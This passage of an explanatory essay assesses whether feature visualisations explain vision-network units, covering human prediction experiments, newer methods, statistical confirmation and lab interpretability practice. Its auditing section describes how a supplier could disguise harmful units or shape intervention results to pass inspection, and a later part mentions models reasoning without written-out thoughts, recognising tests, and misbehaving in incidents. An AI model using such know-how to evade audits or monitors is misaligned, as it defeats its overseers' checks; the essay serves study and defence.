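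They tested this on InceptionV1, using units in the last layer because each of those stands for a known class. They chose ten classes at random and made ten feature visualisations for each. At every layer they computed Spearman's rank correlation between the activations that two images produce. They did so for pairs of photographs from the same class (r_same), for pairs of photographs from different classes (r_diff), and for photographs paired with a feature visualisation of their class (r_vis). The score for a layer is

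(r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

A score of 1 means the feature visualisation resembles a photograph of its class as closely as another photograph of that class would. A score of 0 means it is no closer than a photograph of something else. For example, if the three correlations were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22, the score would be 0.2. The researchers compared only a sample of the possible pairs, because a full comparison of photographs from all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years.

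The score stayed near 0 for the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In many of the early and middle layers, photographs of a class had no more in common with its feature visualisations than with photographs of pizzas or aeroplanes. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a feature visualisation may differ from a photograph in its edges and colours, but they expected a good one to match the photograph in the layers that respond to object parts and complex concepts.

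To test whether the network was simply reacting to unfamiliar images, the researchers recalculated r_same and r_diff with photographs from ImageNet-V2 and from NINCO, which has none of ImageNet's classes. If unfamiliarity were the cause, the network should also have responded differently to two photographs of the same class from these collections. But except in the last few layers, its responses to two such photographs were much more alike than its responses to a photograph and a feature visualisation.

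This control is weaker than it looks because both photographs in each pair came from the same unfamiliar collection, whereas the original test paired a photograph with a feature visualisation. A closer control would compare photographs of cats with paintings or drawings of cats. If those also scored near 0, the low score for feature visualisations might reflect a difference in style that has little to do with activation maximisation. Geirhos and colleagues leave open the possibility that feature visualisations are just much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

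A network does not respond abnormally to an image just because the image is synthetic. *CoSy* (2024) compared photographs with pictures from a text-to-image generator for 50 classes, and found that the output units responded similarly to both. However, that comparison covered only the output, where InceptionV1's score was also at its highest.

### What different paths imply

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images". This claim is broad given that their evidence comes from the output units of one network, and they acknowledge that other networks might give different results. A unit such as the curve detector 3b:379 has only a few layers before it, so the paths that natural images and visualisations take through the network have less opportunity to diverge.

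Similar activations are also only indirect evidence that the network processes two images along the same path. The largest layer in the comparison has 802,816 activations, because each channel has one for every position in the image. Two images with the same features in different places will therefore have poorly correlated activations. Photographs usually have their subject near the centre, while feature visualisations often repeat a feature all over the picture, so some of the gap may come from the layout. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would help to separate the effect of layout from a difference in processing. Conversely, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, the higher scores in the late layers do not prove that the network processed the images along the same path.

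Even if the paths do differ, the visualisation can still correctly show what the unit detects. A cat unit might respond to a synthetic cat through one set of textures and to a photographed cat through another, and "cat" would describe it correctly in both cases. But it would be a mistake to use the synthetic cat to work out which earlier units recognise real cats, and this matters most for anyone reading a circuit diagram.

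Passing the check would not prove much either. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. One unit responds only to the grass, but its feature visualisation shows a realistic cow in a meadow. The picture would excite the same units as the photographs and so pass the check, even though it wrongly suggests that the unit responds to cows. Dataset examples pass almost by definition, because photographs of the class define a score of 1, yet they too can mislead in a network that nobody has manipulated. The check can therefore be used to compare synthetic methods with each other, but not to decide whether synthetic or real images are the better guide.

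### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

An image is useful, whatever path it takes through the network, if someone who has seen it can predict the unit's response to other images. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on channels throughout InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants had to choose which of two new photographs excites a channel more. For reference, they saw nine images that excite the channel strongly and nine that excite it least, which were either feature visualisations or photographs. In a control condition, they saw no reference images.

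Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualisations, 92% with photographs, and close to the chance level of 50% with no images. With photographs they were also more confident, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. The researchers had included photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that they worked better. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72% correct for feature visualisations and 91% for photographs.

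People who knew about neural networks did not do significantly better than people who didn't. Using channels that researchers had singled out as easy to interpret didn't help much either. Showing fewer images did affect accuracy. When people saw only one image that strongly excited the channel, they were right 64% of the time if it was a feature visualisation and 73% if it was a photograph.

The photographs had an advantage because the questions were also about photographs. Someone can match one snowy slope to another without knowing whether the unit responds to the snow or the skis. Borowski and colleagues reply that these methods are meant to explain how units respond to natural images. That is a fair answer about which aid is more useful, but it leaves open whether feature visualisations are better at showing what causes a unit to respond, which is Olah and colleagues' main argument for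 them.

### Covering part of a photograph

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test of that argument. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eyes, for example, should be able to predict that covering the eyes will lower its activation much more than covering the tail.

The researchers made two copies of photographs that strongly excite a unit in InceptionV1 and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels, about a sixth of the image, in each copy. They placed the square where it lowered the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants chose the copy they thought excited the unit more. Fifty people recruited online took part in each condition, and two of the researchers completed every condition as experts.

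| Images shown as help | Correct, online participants | Correct, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nine feature visualisations | 67% | 69% |
| Nine dataset examples | 67% | 73% |
| Five dataset examples and four feature visualisations | 67% | 68% |
| Nine dataset examples, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

(The paper's abstract gives 68% for feature visualisations.) Every kind of image helped a little, and feature visualisations had no significant advantage over the others. Some of the success did not depend on the images. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible was right 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer patch.

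This result counts against the claim that synthetic images are better at separating causes from coincidences, at least for people looking at them this way. It doesn't show that photographs are better, because the difference was not significant, though Geirhos and colleagues cite it alongside the previous experiment as evidence that photographs help people more. They also suggest that the different paths might explain the advantage of photographs. That is possible, but they measured the paths for output units, and the participants judged units inside the network.

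The third row of the table shows how people scored when they saw synthetic images and photographs together. The researchers had hoped that combining the precision of synthetic images with the familiarity of photographs would improve scores, but it didn't. This result calls for some caution because the total stayed at nine images, so people who saw both kinds saw fewer of each. The test also used ordinary units and asked only about activations, so it has little bearing on whether a mismatch between the two kinds of image would alert an examiner to a manipulated unit.

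The square also has a fixed size and shape, so it may cover only part of what activates the unit, or cover other things too. People did better when the two copies differed more in activation. Scores varied far more between units than between kinds of image.

### Larger networks and harder questions

Networks developed after InceptionV1, which dates from 2014, might have been easier to understand. Larger networks have more units, so each unit could specialise in one thing. Zimmermann and colleagues tested nine networks using the first task, in which people choose between two photographs. The smallest network was InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, and the largest had 89 million. Two were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

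None of the networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. People shown photographs were right about 80% of the time for all of them, though somewhat less often for the two newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer. Photographs helped more than feature visualisations in every network where Zimmermann and colleagues compared the two. They did not test feature visualisations on the transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make them. In the other networks, feature visualisations may have been at a disadvantage, since researchers had developed the method mainly on InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the method's most important settings for each network but could not redesign the method itself.

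Feature visualisations worked noticeably better on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes than on an ordinary ResNet-50. Even on the adversarially trained network, photographs were far more helpful.

People did not reliably understand the same units from photographs as from feature visualisations. Scores for the two were moderately correlated in a few networks, but there was no general pattern. In principle, showing both could help, because one image could be useful where the other fails. Showing both did not help in this way in the covering experiment, but nobody tried it on this easier task.

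All these scores come from the easiest possible questions, which pair one of the photographs that excite the unit most in the whole dataset with one of those that excite it least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two versions of ResNet-50 with slightly less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, so that about one photograph in a hundred still excited the unit more than the stronger of the pair. Accuracy fell almost to chance when people had feature visualisations to help them. It also dropped sharply when they had example photographs instead, and in that case it fell further when the questions came from the 95th and 85th percentiles.

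The harder questions might have been unfair if the strongest activations came from a separate group of images and the unit responded to something different at lower activations. The researchers found that activations tapered off smoothly, without a second peak. This makes a sudden change of behaviour less likely, but what a unit responds to can still change as activations decline smoothly, as shown by the dog-like images that weakly activate a snow channel.

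### Why correct predictions are compatible with the theorems

Geirhos and colleagues proved that a unit's strongest and weakest inputs cannot guarantee useful predictions about its other responses, yet people who see approximations of those inputs predict better than chance. Part of the reason is that participants only have to rank two photographs that the researchers chose because the unit responds to them very differently, while the theorems cover its response to any input.

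The one-pixel functions f₁ and f₂ from the discussion of the theorems illustrate the difference, together with a third function, f₃, which rises to 0.9 at x = 0.3, falls to 0.1 at x = 0.6 and then rises to 1. All three have their minimum at x = 0 and their maximum at x = 1. In this example, the reader always picks whichever input is closer to the maximum.

| Question | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
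| Is the activation higher at 0.1 or at 0.9? | 0.002, 0.802 | 0.198, 0.998 | 0.3, 0.775 |
| Is it higher at 0.3 or at 0.6? | 0.006, 0.208 | 0.594, 0.992 | 0.9, 0.1 |

The rule answers the first question correctly for all three functions but fails on the second for f₃, although the reader has received the same information about each function. Questions about extremes are easy because the inputs lie close to ones the reader has seen, and the drop to near chance at the 99th percentile is consistent with this explanation.

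However, the drop does not confirm the theorems, because participants saw only approximations of the true extremes and may not have understood them. With better images or more practice, viewers might still do well in the middle of the range.

The experiments show how ordinary units behave on average, which the theorems do not cover. If people's way of reading the pictures misled them on as many units as it helped them, the average score would be 50%. A score of 82% therefore means that helpful units are much more common in InceptionV1, at least for extreme photographs. In the covering experiment, people also scored clearly below chance on one unit in an early layer. The test used only ten sets of photographs, so the choice of photographs may explain this score, but a misleading unit in an unaltered network would produce the same result.

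### Whether newer methods do better

The experiments up to this point used the method from *Feature Visualization*, which dates from 2017. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, noticed that for large modern networks this method produces far more fine detail than photographs contain. Their own method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves. The magnitude of each wave is its strength, and its phase determines where its peaks fall. An image x is then

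x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ))

where r holds the magnitudes, φ the phases, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. MACO fixes r at the average for real photographs and lets the search change only φ. People rely mainly on phase to recognise objects, so the search keeps control of what matters most to a viewer.

Fel and colleagues ran the covering test on MACO with 174 people, using output units from three networks. People did significantly better with MACO than with the 2017 method, which was not significantly better than showing no images. The 2017 method did worse here than in the earlier experiment, perhaps because an output unit stands for a whole object and people can often guess which one from the photograph they are shown. The experiment had no condition with dataset examples, so it doesn't show whether MACO helps people as much as those examples do.

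Fel and colleagues did not run the path check, which appeared in the same month, but they made a related measurement. They calculated how far each feature visualisation lies from photographs of its class, using activations in the middle of the network. For a ResNet, the distance was 1,248 with MACO and 1,837 with the 2017 method. They give no corresponding distance between one photograph and others, so the results show that MACO's visualisations are closer to photographs than the 2017 method's, but not whether they are about as close as photographs are to each other.

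Making visualisations look more like photographs can also make them activate the target unit less. When Fel and colleagues removed the transparency mask, random crops and noise that MACO uses, the activation of the target unit rose from 5.1 to 11.7, while the distance from photographs grew by about a quarter. They warn that a picture may have to look unnatural to reveal an unwanted feature that the network has learned, and that such a picture would score worse on their measures.

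Görgün and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 often misclassifies its own feature visualisations. It assigned only 29% of MACO's images and 21% of those from the 2017 method to the class they were meant to represent. It classified one MACO image for "Maltese dog" as a silky terrier, with coral reef ranked second. This can happen because optimising an image to raise one class score does not stop another from rising higher. Fel and colleagues had reported that six other classifiers correctly classified between 82% and 97% of the MACO images made from a ResNet. The two tests used different networks and settings, so neither gives a general success rate for MACO.

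VITAL, their own method, reached 99.9% on the same ResNet-50. It would probably do well on the path check too, but a good score would mean less than for other methods, because VITAL's search aims directly at similar activations in several layers. Görgün and colleagues instead show a map of a single late layer for five dog breeds. VITAL's images fall among the photographs of the right breed, while the 2017 method's images cluster away from all the photographs. Such maps distort distances, but this is informal evidence that InceptionV1 is not the only network to process the older images differently.

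They also repeated the covering test with 42 people. For nine units inside the network, people answered 120 of 126 questions correctly with VITAL (95%), 112 with MACO (89%) and 110 with the 2017 method (87%). For four output units, VITAL and an older method called DeepInversion both reached 100%. The 2017 method scored far higher here than in the original experiment, where it reached 67%, which suggests that these questions were easier. The test had no condition with photographs and none without images, so we can't tell how much of the success came from the visualisations.

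In a larger study, 58 people rated how well feature visualisations matched a given word or a set of photographs, and described others in their own words. VITAL scored much higher than the other methods on all three tasks. These results measure whether people can recognise what a picture shows, not whether it accurately represents what the unit responds to. Much of the clarity of VITAL's pictures comes from the photographs it imitates. When the researchers added 20 photographs of other things to the 50 or so it uses for a class, ResNet-50 still recognised nearly all the resulting pictures, but the share CLIP recognised fell from 67% to 47%.

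Researchers have also changed the direction of the search. The method in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) starts from a photograph instead of noise and takes only a few steps. For any one image, an output unit's score can be written as a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and the method moves the image in the direction of those weights. In a network with ReLUs this direction is normally the same as the gradient, but the method changes it by softening the ReLUs in the backward pass, so that a unit that only just failed to fire still contributes a little. After ten steps towards "ostrich", necks and beaks appear in photographs that contain no ostriches.

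Replacing the gradient in this way improved results in 46 of 60 comparisons on automated measures of faithfulness, stability and localisation. None of these measures tests whether people can predict activations, or whether the altered photographs follow the same path through the network as real ones. Starting from a photograph might help with the path, but a test of this would need to include the original photograph for comparison, because a barely changed image will excite most of the same units anyway.

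## Exploring with these explanations and confirming with them

People who have seen a unit's pictures predict its responses better than chance but are still wrong quite often, so a researcher needs to check any guess based on a picture. Statisticians have long separated guessing from checking. From about 1970, John Tukey promoted exploratory data analysis, in which an analyst summarises and plots data to see what it suggests. In confirmatory analysis, the analyst chooses a hypothesis and a test for it before looking at the data. Both are useful, but an analyst cannot use the same data for both, because a hypothesis chosen because it fits certain data will fit those data even if it is false.

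Sometimes the only data available to test an idea are the data that suggested it. Tukey called this "uncomfortable science". A typical example is Bode's law, a simple numerical rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun. People arrived at it by fitting rules to the planets they knew, which left very few planets to test it on. Someone studying a neural network, however, can usually run it on as many new photographs as they like.

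On a conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues say feature visualisation is best for exploration and generating hypotheses, "not for reliability or confirmation". In their paper, they also ask anyone who proposes a new visualisation method to run the path check on it, and recommend always combining the images with other methods, such as dataset examples.

Feature visualisations and dataset examples both show only what activates a unit most, so using them together can suggest a hypothesis but not confirm it. To confirm it, a researcher has to make a prediction that could turn out wrong, then test it on images that weren't used to form the hypothesis.

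### False finds in a search of many units

Suppose a researcher looks for units that respond to musical instruments in a layer of 2,048 units. Suppose also that 0.5% of units with no connection to instruments would still show them in their top images by chance. The search will then turn up about

2,048 × 0.005 ≈ 10

false finds, and the chance that it turns up none is only about 1 in 29,000. If the layer also has five real instrument detectors, the researcher has about fifteen candidates, two thirds of them false. The top images cannot separate the false from the real, because every unit is on the list for showing instruments.

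New photographs can separate the real detectors from the false candidates. Each false candidate has only a 0.5% chance of showing instruments again, so on average 0.05 of the ten will pass, while the real detectors should all pass. Alternatively, researchers can require much stronger evidence in the original search. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of a false find by the number of units, so a 5% risk for the whole layer allows a risk of 0.05/2,048, or about 0.000024, for each unit.

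The correction requires a known chance rate, which is hard to calculate for themes that people notice by eye. The rate can also be much higher when any theme counts. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' study, annotators found patterns in 14% of randomly drawn sets of sentences. At that rate, a search of 2,048 units would yield about 287 meaningless themes.

New photographs from the same source do not correct every error. If the instruments in a collection nearly always appear in someone's hands, a unit that responds to hands will again appear to respond to instruments. To tell which one the unit responds to, the researcher needs photographs of each without the other.

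In 2009, neuroscientists showed how an analysis that was standard at the time could produce false positives. They put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The analysis identified places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

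*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration with a BERT language model whose weights are random. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and compared its activations with whether each sentence was positive or negative. Several correlations were nominally significant, although the network had learned nothing. Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove these, but not effects that are large compared with chance and no larger than in a random network. Researchers can catch those only by running the same analysis on a network with random weights and comparing the results.

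### A worked test

In this invented example, a researcher looks through a layer of 2,048 units and finds one whose top ten training photographs all show dogs. Its feature visualisation shows fur and something like a snout. The researcher hypothesises that the unit detects dogs.

The researcher writes down a prediction before opening any new photographs. The unit counts as active if its activation is above 1. At least 80% of the photographs that activate it should show a dog, and at least 80% of the photographs of dogs should activate it. If either share is lower, the hypothesis is false. The researcher also writes down what counts as a dog (a wolf or a toy does not), because it would be tempting later to settle doubtful cases in favour of the hypothesis.

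The test uses 50,000 photographs that were in neither the training data nor the first search. The researcher sorts them into four bands by activation and draws a random sample from each. Assistants who cannot see the activations mark which photographs show a dog. The samples from the two lower bands are larger because those bands contain most of the photographs. In the lowest band, each sampled photograph represents 40 in the band.

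| Activation | Photographs in the band | First sample: dogs | Second sample: furry mammals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | 500 | 96 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Above 1, up to 3 | 2,000 | 45 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Above 0, up to 1 | 7,500 | 10 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| 0 | 40,000 | 1 of 1,000 | 2 of 1,000 |

Scaling the first sample up to the full bands gives 480 + 900 = 1,380 dogs among the 2,500 photographs that activate the unit, and 75 + 40 = 115 dogs among the rest. The unit is therefore active for 92% of the dogs, but only 55% of the photographs that activate it show a dog, so the hypothesis has failed. If the researcher had sampled only the top band, finding 96 dogs in 100 photographs would have looked like confirmation.

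Many of the other photographs in the second band show cats, foxes and bears, so the researcher suspects that the unit detects furry mammals. The first sample cannot confirm an idea that it suggested, so the researcher writes down a new prediction with the same 80% limits and draws new photographs from each band. This time, 2,295 of the 2,500 photographs that activate the unit show a furry mammal (92%), and the unit is active for 2,295 of an estimated 2,525 furry mammals (91%). Both shares would stay above 80% even if every sample were at the unfavourable end of its 95% margin of error.

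This is good evidence that the unit responds to furry mammals, but the network might not use the unit to recognise them. The researcher therefore also predicts that setting the unit's activation to zero will lower the score of the correct class more for furry mammals than for other subjects. For furry mammals, the score should also fall more than when other units are set to zero, because switching off any unit disturbs the network a little. As controls, the researcher picks 100 units at random from those in the layer with a similar average activation.

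Setting the unit to zero lowers the correct class's score by an average of 0.30 for furry mammals and 0.02 for everything else. None of the 100 controls lowers the score for furry mammals by as much. If the unit were no different from the controls, it would have the largest effect of the 101 only about 1% of the time, so the prediction has held.

The test would have failed if the score had fallen as much for cars as for cats, or if many controls had produced the same effect. The researcher could then still say that the unit responds to furry mammals, but would have no evidence that the network relies on it to recognise them. Even the successful test doesn't explain why about 205 photographs without a furry mammal activate the unit, and some of them may share another trigger.

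### Standards for confirmation

Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a hypothesis, starting from the claim that neurons selective for some feature are the foundation of how networks function. Nobody could refute this, because "foundation" has no clear meaning. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable but weak, since some may turn up by chance. A stronger prediction is that removing them will lower the network's accuracy. In the strongest version, removing curve-selective neurons should lower accuracy on round objects, and the drop should be larger for more selective neurons. This version also includes an alternative hypothesis, that the network relies more on combinations of neurons, in which case removing a curve-selective direction should do more damage than removing single neurons.

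They also advise researchers to be most sceptical of the pictures they find most intuitive, and to use numbers and a baseline wherever possible. The worked test follows much of this advice, but it includes no rival hypothesis about directions. A researcher could add one by finding the direction in the layer that best separates furry mammals from everything else, then comparing the effect of removing that direction with the effect of removing the unit.

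Huang and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% with the best-scoring labels. The neurons activated on 64% of the text that matched their labels, and the labels covered only 50% of the text that activated the neurons.

These labels had scored at least 0.8 out of 1 on the original test, which used five passages that activated the neuron most and five random ones. Suppose a label says "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron responds only to 2000. The error shows up only if a passage mentions 2001. If one passage in a thousand does, five random passages have about a 0.5% chance of including one. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by writing sentences to fit each label. Among the neurons they tested, the original score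 barely correlated with the label's accuracy (−0.1).

They also tested whether the model uses these neurons. For example, given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. The researchers replaced a neuron's activation with the one it has for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. They found no task in which changing one neuron had such an effect. They also changed groups of neurons, comparing those picked out by GPT-4's labels with random neurons and with neurons whose activations closely tracked the concept. The neurons that tracked the concept had by far the strongest effect, so the test could detect an effect where there was one.

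Vague labels make errors hard to count. More than 30% of the labels contained the words "related to". With a label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items", it is unclear whether a response to pasta fits the label or counts as an error.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report the uncertainty of their results, compare them with results from a network that lacks the supposed mechanism, and state whether other explanations fit equally well. The comparison need not take much computation. If a result beats those from 20 randomised versions of the network, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

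More data does not always show which explanation is right. In the worked test, nearly everything with fur in the photographs might be a mammal, so they would fit a fur detector as well as a detector of furry mammals. A larger sample of the same kind would not help, but photographs of fur coats and rugs would. Until someone has run such a test, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of picking one.

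Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on the history of neuroscience to separate claims that researchers often conflate. Information can be present in a network without affecting its answers. A unit can affect the answers without anyone knowing what it contributes. Even if we know what each unit contributes, we may not know how the units depend on one another. Each step from one claim to the next needs its own evidence. The worked test shows that the unit affects the answers, but not what it contributes to the later layers.

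They also treat the choice of what to study as a hypothesis. A researcher who searches single units will find some that look meaningful, even if the network mainly uses combinations of them. One way to check is to retrain the network from a different starting point and see what stays the same. Hu and colleagues cite research in which individual features from sparse autoencoders varied between training runs, but the features as a group covered much the same set of directions. A claim about a group of directions may therefore be more general than a claim about one unit, which may hold for only one network.

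Much current research still falls short of these standards. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* rates the hypotheses in work that intervenes on networks as weakly to moderately falsifiable.

### What interventions cannot settle

A network may still use a unit even if switching it off changes nothing. Suppose a later layer computes max(a, b) from two units whose activations are both 1. Switching off either one leaves the result at 1, and only switching off both reduces it to 0. Networks contain many such redundancies. When researchers switch off attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words, later parts partly compensate. Hu and colleagues note that how much they compensate varies between inputs.

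An experiment on mice shows how to deal with this. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, activity in both halves of a region at the front of its brain predicts the movement. When neuroscientists briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. The halves could therefore back each other up, which silencing only one would not have revealed. Someone examining a neural network can likewise switch off the most similar units together.

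A large effect can also be misleading. When researchers suddenly silence one brain region in zebra finches, the birds stop singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, their song recovers. Sudden silencing disrupts the regions that normally receive its signals, so the immediate effect exaggerates how much singing depends on the silenced region. Setting a unit to zero can similarly disrupt later layers, because the resulting combination of activations may never occur with ordinary photographs.

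Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another, can give different results depending on how the researcher alters the input and measures the outcome. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that patching a combination of units can activate a pathway the network does not normally use, and researchers may mistake the effect for evidence about the normal pathway.

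Leavitt and Morcos point out a further limit of switching off units in a trained network. Doing so shows how the network performs without a unit it developed with, but not whether it needed to develop such a unit in the first place. To test this, they trained networks under a penalty that discouraged units from favouring particular classes. The networks largely did without class-favouring units, and some performed better.

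### Testing a supplier's network

All these standards protect researchers from chance results and wishful thinking, which is mostly enough when they study a network nobody has manipulated. An auditor also has to consider what the supplier might have done to pass the test. If the auditor in the worked test had received the network from a supplier, several steps would need to change.

The auditor should not use pictures alone to decide which units to test, because a supplier can make a harmful unit look harmless. Choosing units at random avoids this but requires many tests. If 10 of 2,048 units have false pictures, a random choice of 100 units has about a 39% chance of including at least one of them. With 500 units, the chance rises to about 94%. These figures are the chances of finding a false picture only if the test detects every one among the chosen units.

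The supplier should also never have seen the photographs. A supplier could prepare a network for a public collection such as ImageNet's validation set, but not for specific photographs that the auditor collects after receiving the network. The auditor should also keep the choice of tests secret until the supplier has handed over the network.

Interventions are less secure than tests on ordinary photographs, because a supplier who wants a working network has to preserve its answers to those photographs but not its behaviour when someone switches a unit off. The supplier might therefore be able to shape the result of an intervention, much as Geirhos and colleagues shaped the result of a search. The supplier could also spread a function over many units, so that switching off one has little effect.

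Auditors also usually have a different goal from researchers. A researcher may want to show that a certain unit detects furry mammals, while an auditor may want to show that nothing in the network discriminates by gender, which no number of correctly explained units can prove. In the AlexNet that Nanfack and colleagues altered, the gender bias faded from the units but largely remained in the answers, so an auditor has to test the answers directly. Tests of individual units can help explain any bias in the answers.

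### Current practice at laboratories

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved their interpretability teams towards work whose results they can check against a practical goal. Much of this work studies language models, using tools that read internal activity instead of producing pictures, but researchers still have to decide how much a plausible explanation proves.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away during 2025 from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses problems that matter directly for safety and measures its progress with experiments. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for objective proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a safety goal. One of its examples is Anthropic's work on whether a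 Claude model recognises that it is being tested, in which a simple method of steering the model by changing its activations worked better than more complex methods.

Such tasks make it harder to mistake a convincing picture for a useful one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares this practical outlook but warns that a method can do well on a useful task for the wrong reasons. The method's score still needs a margin of error and a comparison with a suitable baseline.

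Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team used to focus on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's answers and written reasoning may become less effective for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

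Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activations directly. Other evidence can confirm or refute an alarm from such a monitor, but the absence of an alarm does not establish that a model is safe.

The team also investigates incidents in which models have misbehaved, which often requires finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted. A single incident offers little data, but researchers can use it to form a hypothesis and then test that hypothesis by running the model again in altered versions of the situation.

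Anthropic also publishes work it has not yet confirmed. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for reading out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. In the introduction, Anthropic asks readers to treat such results as a colleague's preliminary remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". Publishing with this caveat lets other researchers try an idea early without mistaking it for an established finding.

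### The value of exploration without confirmation

The search for instrument detectors was worthwhile even though two thirds of its candidates were false. It narrowed 2,048 units to 15 candidates, raising the share of real detectors from about one in 400 to one in three, so far fewer units needed careful testing.

Exploration can also suggest hypotheses that nobody would otherwise have thought of. Nguyen and colleagues had no particular reason to suspect that a captioning network inferred birds from branches until they saw its synthetic images. They might never have run the test that confirmed this if they had needed to justify every picture before looking at it.

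Critics of these explanations largely agree that they can be used for exploration. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition "an indispensable first step" and say that a method can suggest a hypothesis even if it cannot test it. Huang and colleagues think that GPT-4's labels can be useful for exploring hypotheses, despite their high error rates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* explicitly exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements, because the purpose of such work is to generate hypotheses.

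A researcher can sometimes act on a picture without confirming what it shows about the network. If every feature visualisation comes out in the wrong colours, a developer can look for a mistake in the code that loads the images. Finding one explains the colours, and if there is none, the developer has lost perhaps an hour. Acting on an unconfirmed idea is reasonable when errors do so little harm and are so easy to discover. When a doctor uses an attribution map to choose where to take a biopsy, an error can do much more harm and is harder to discover.
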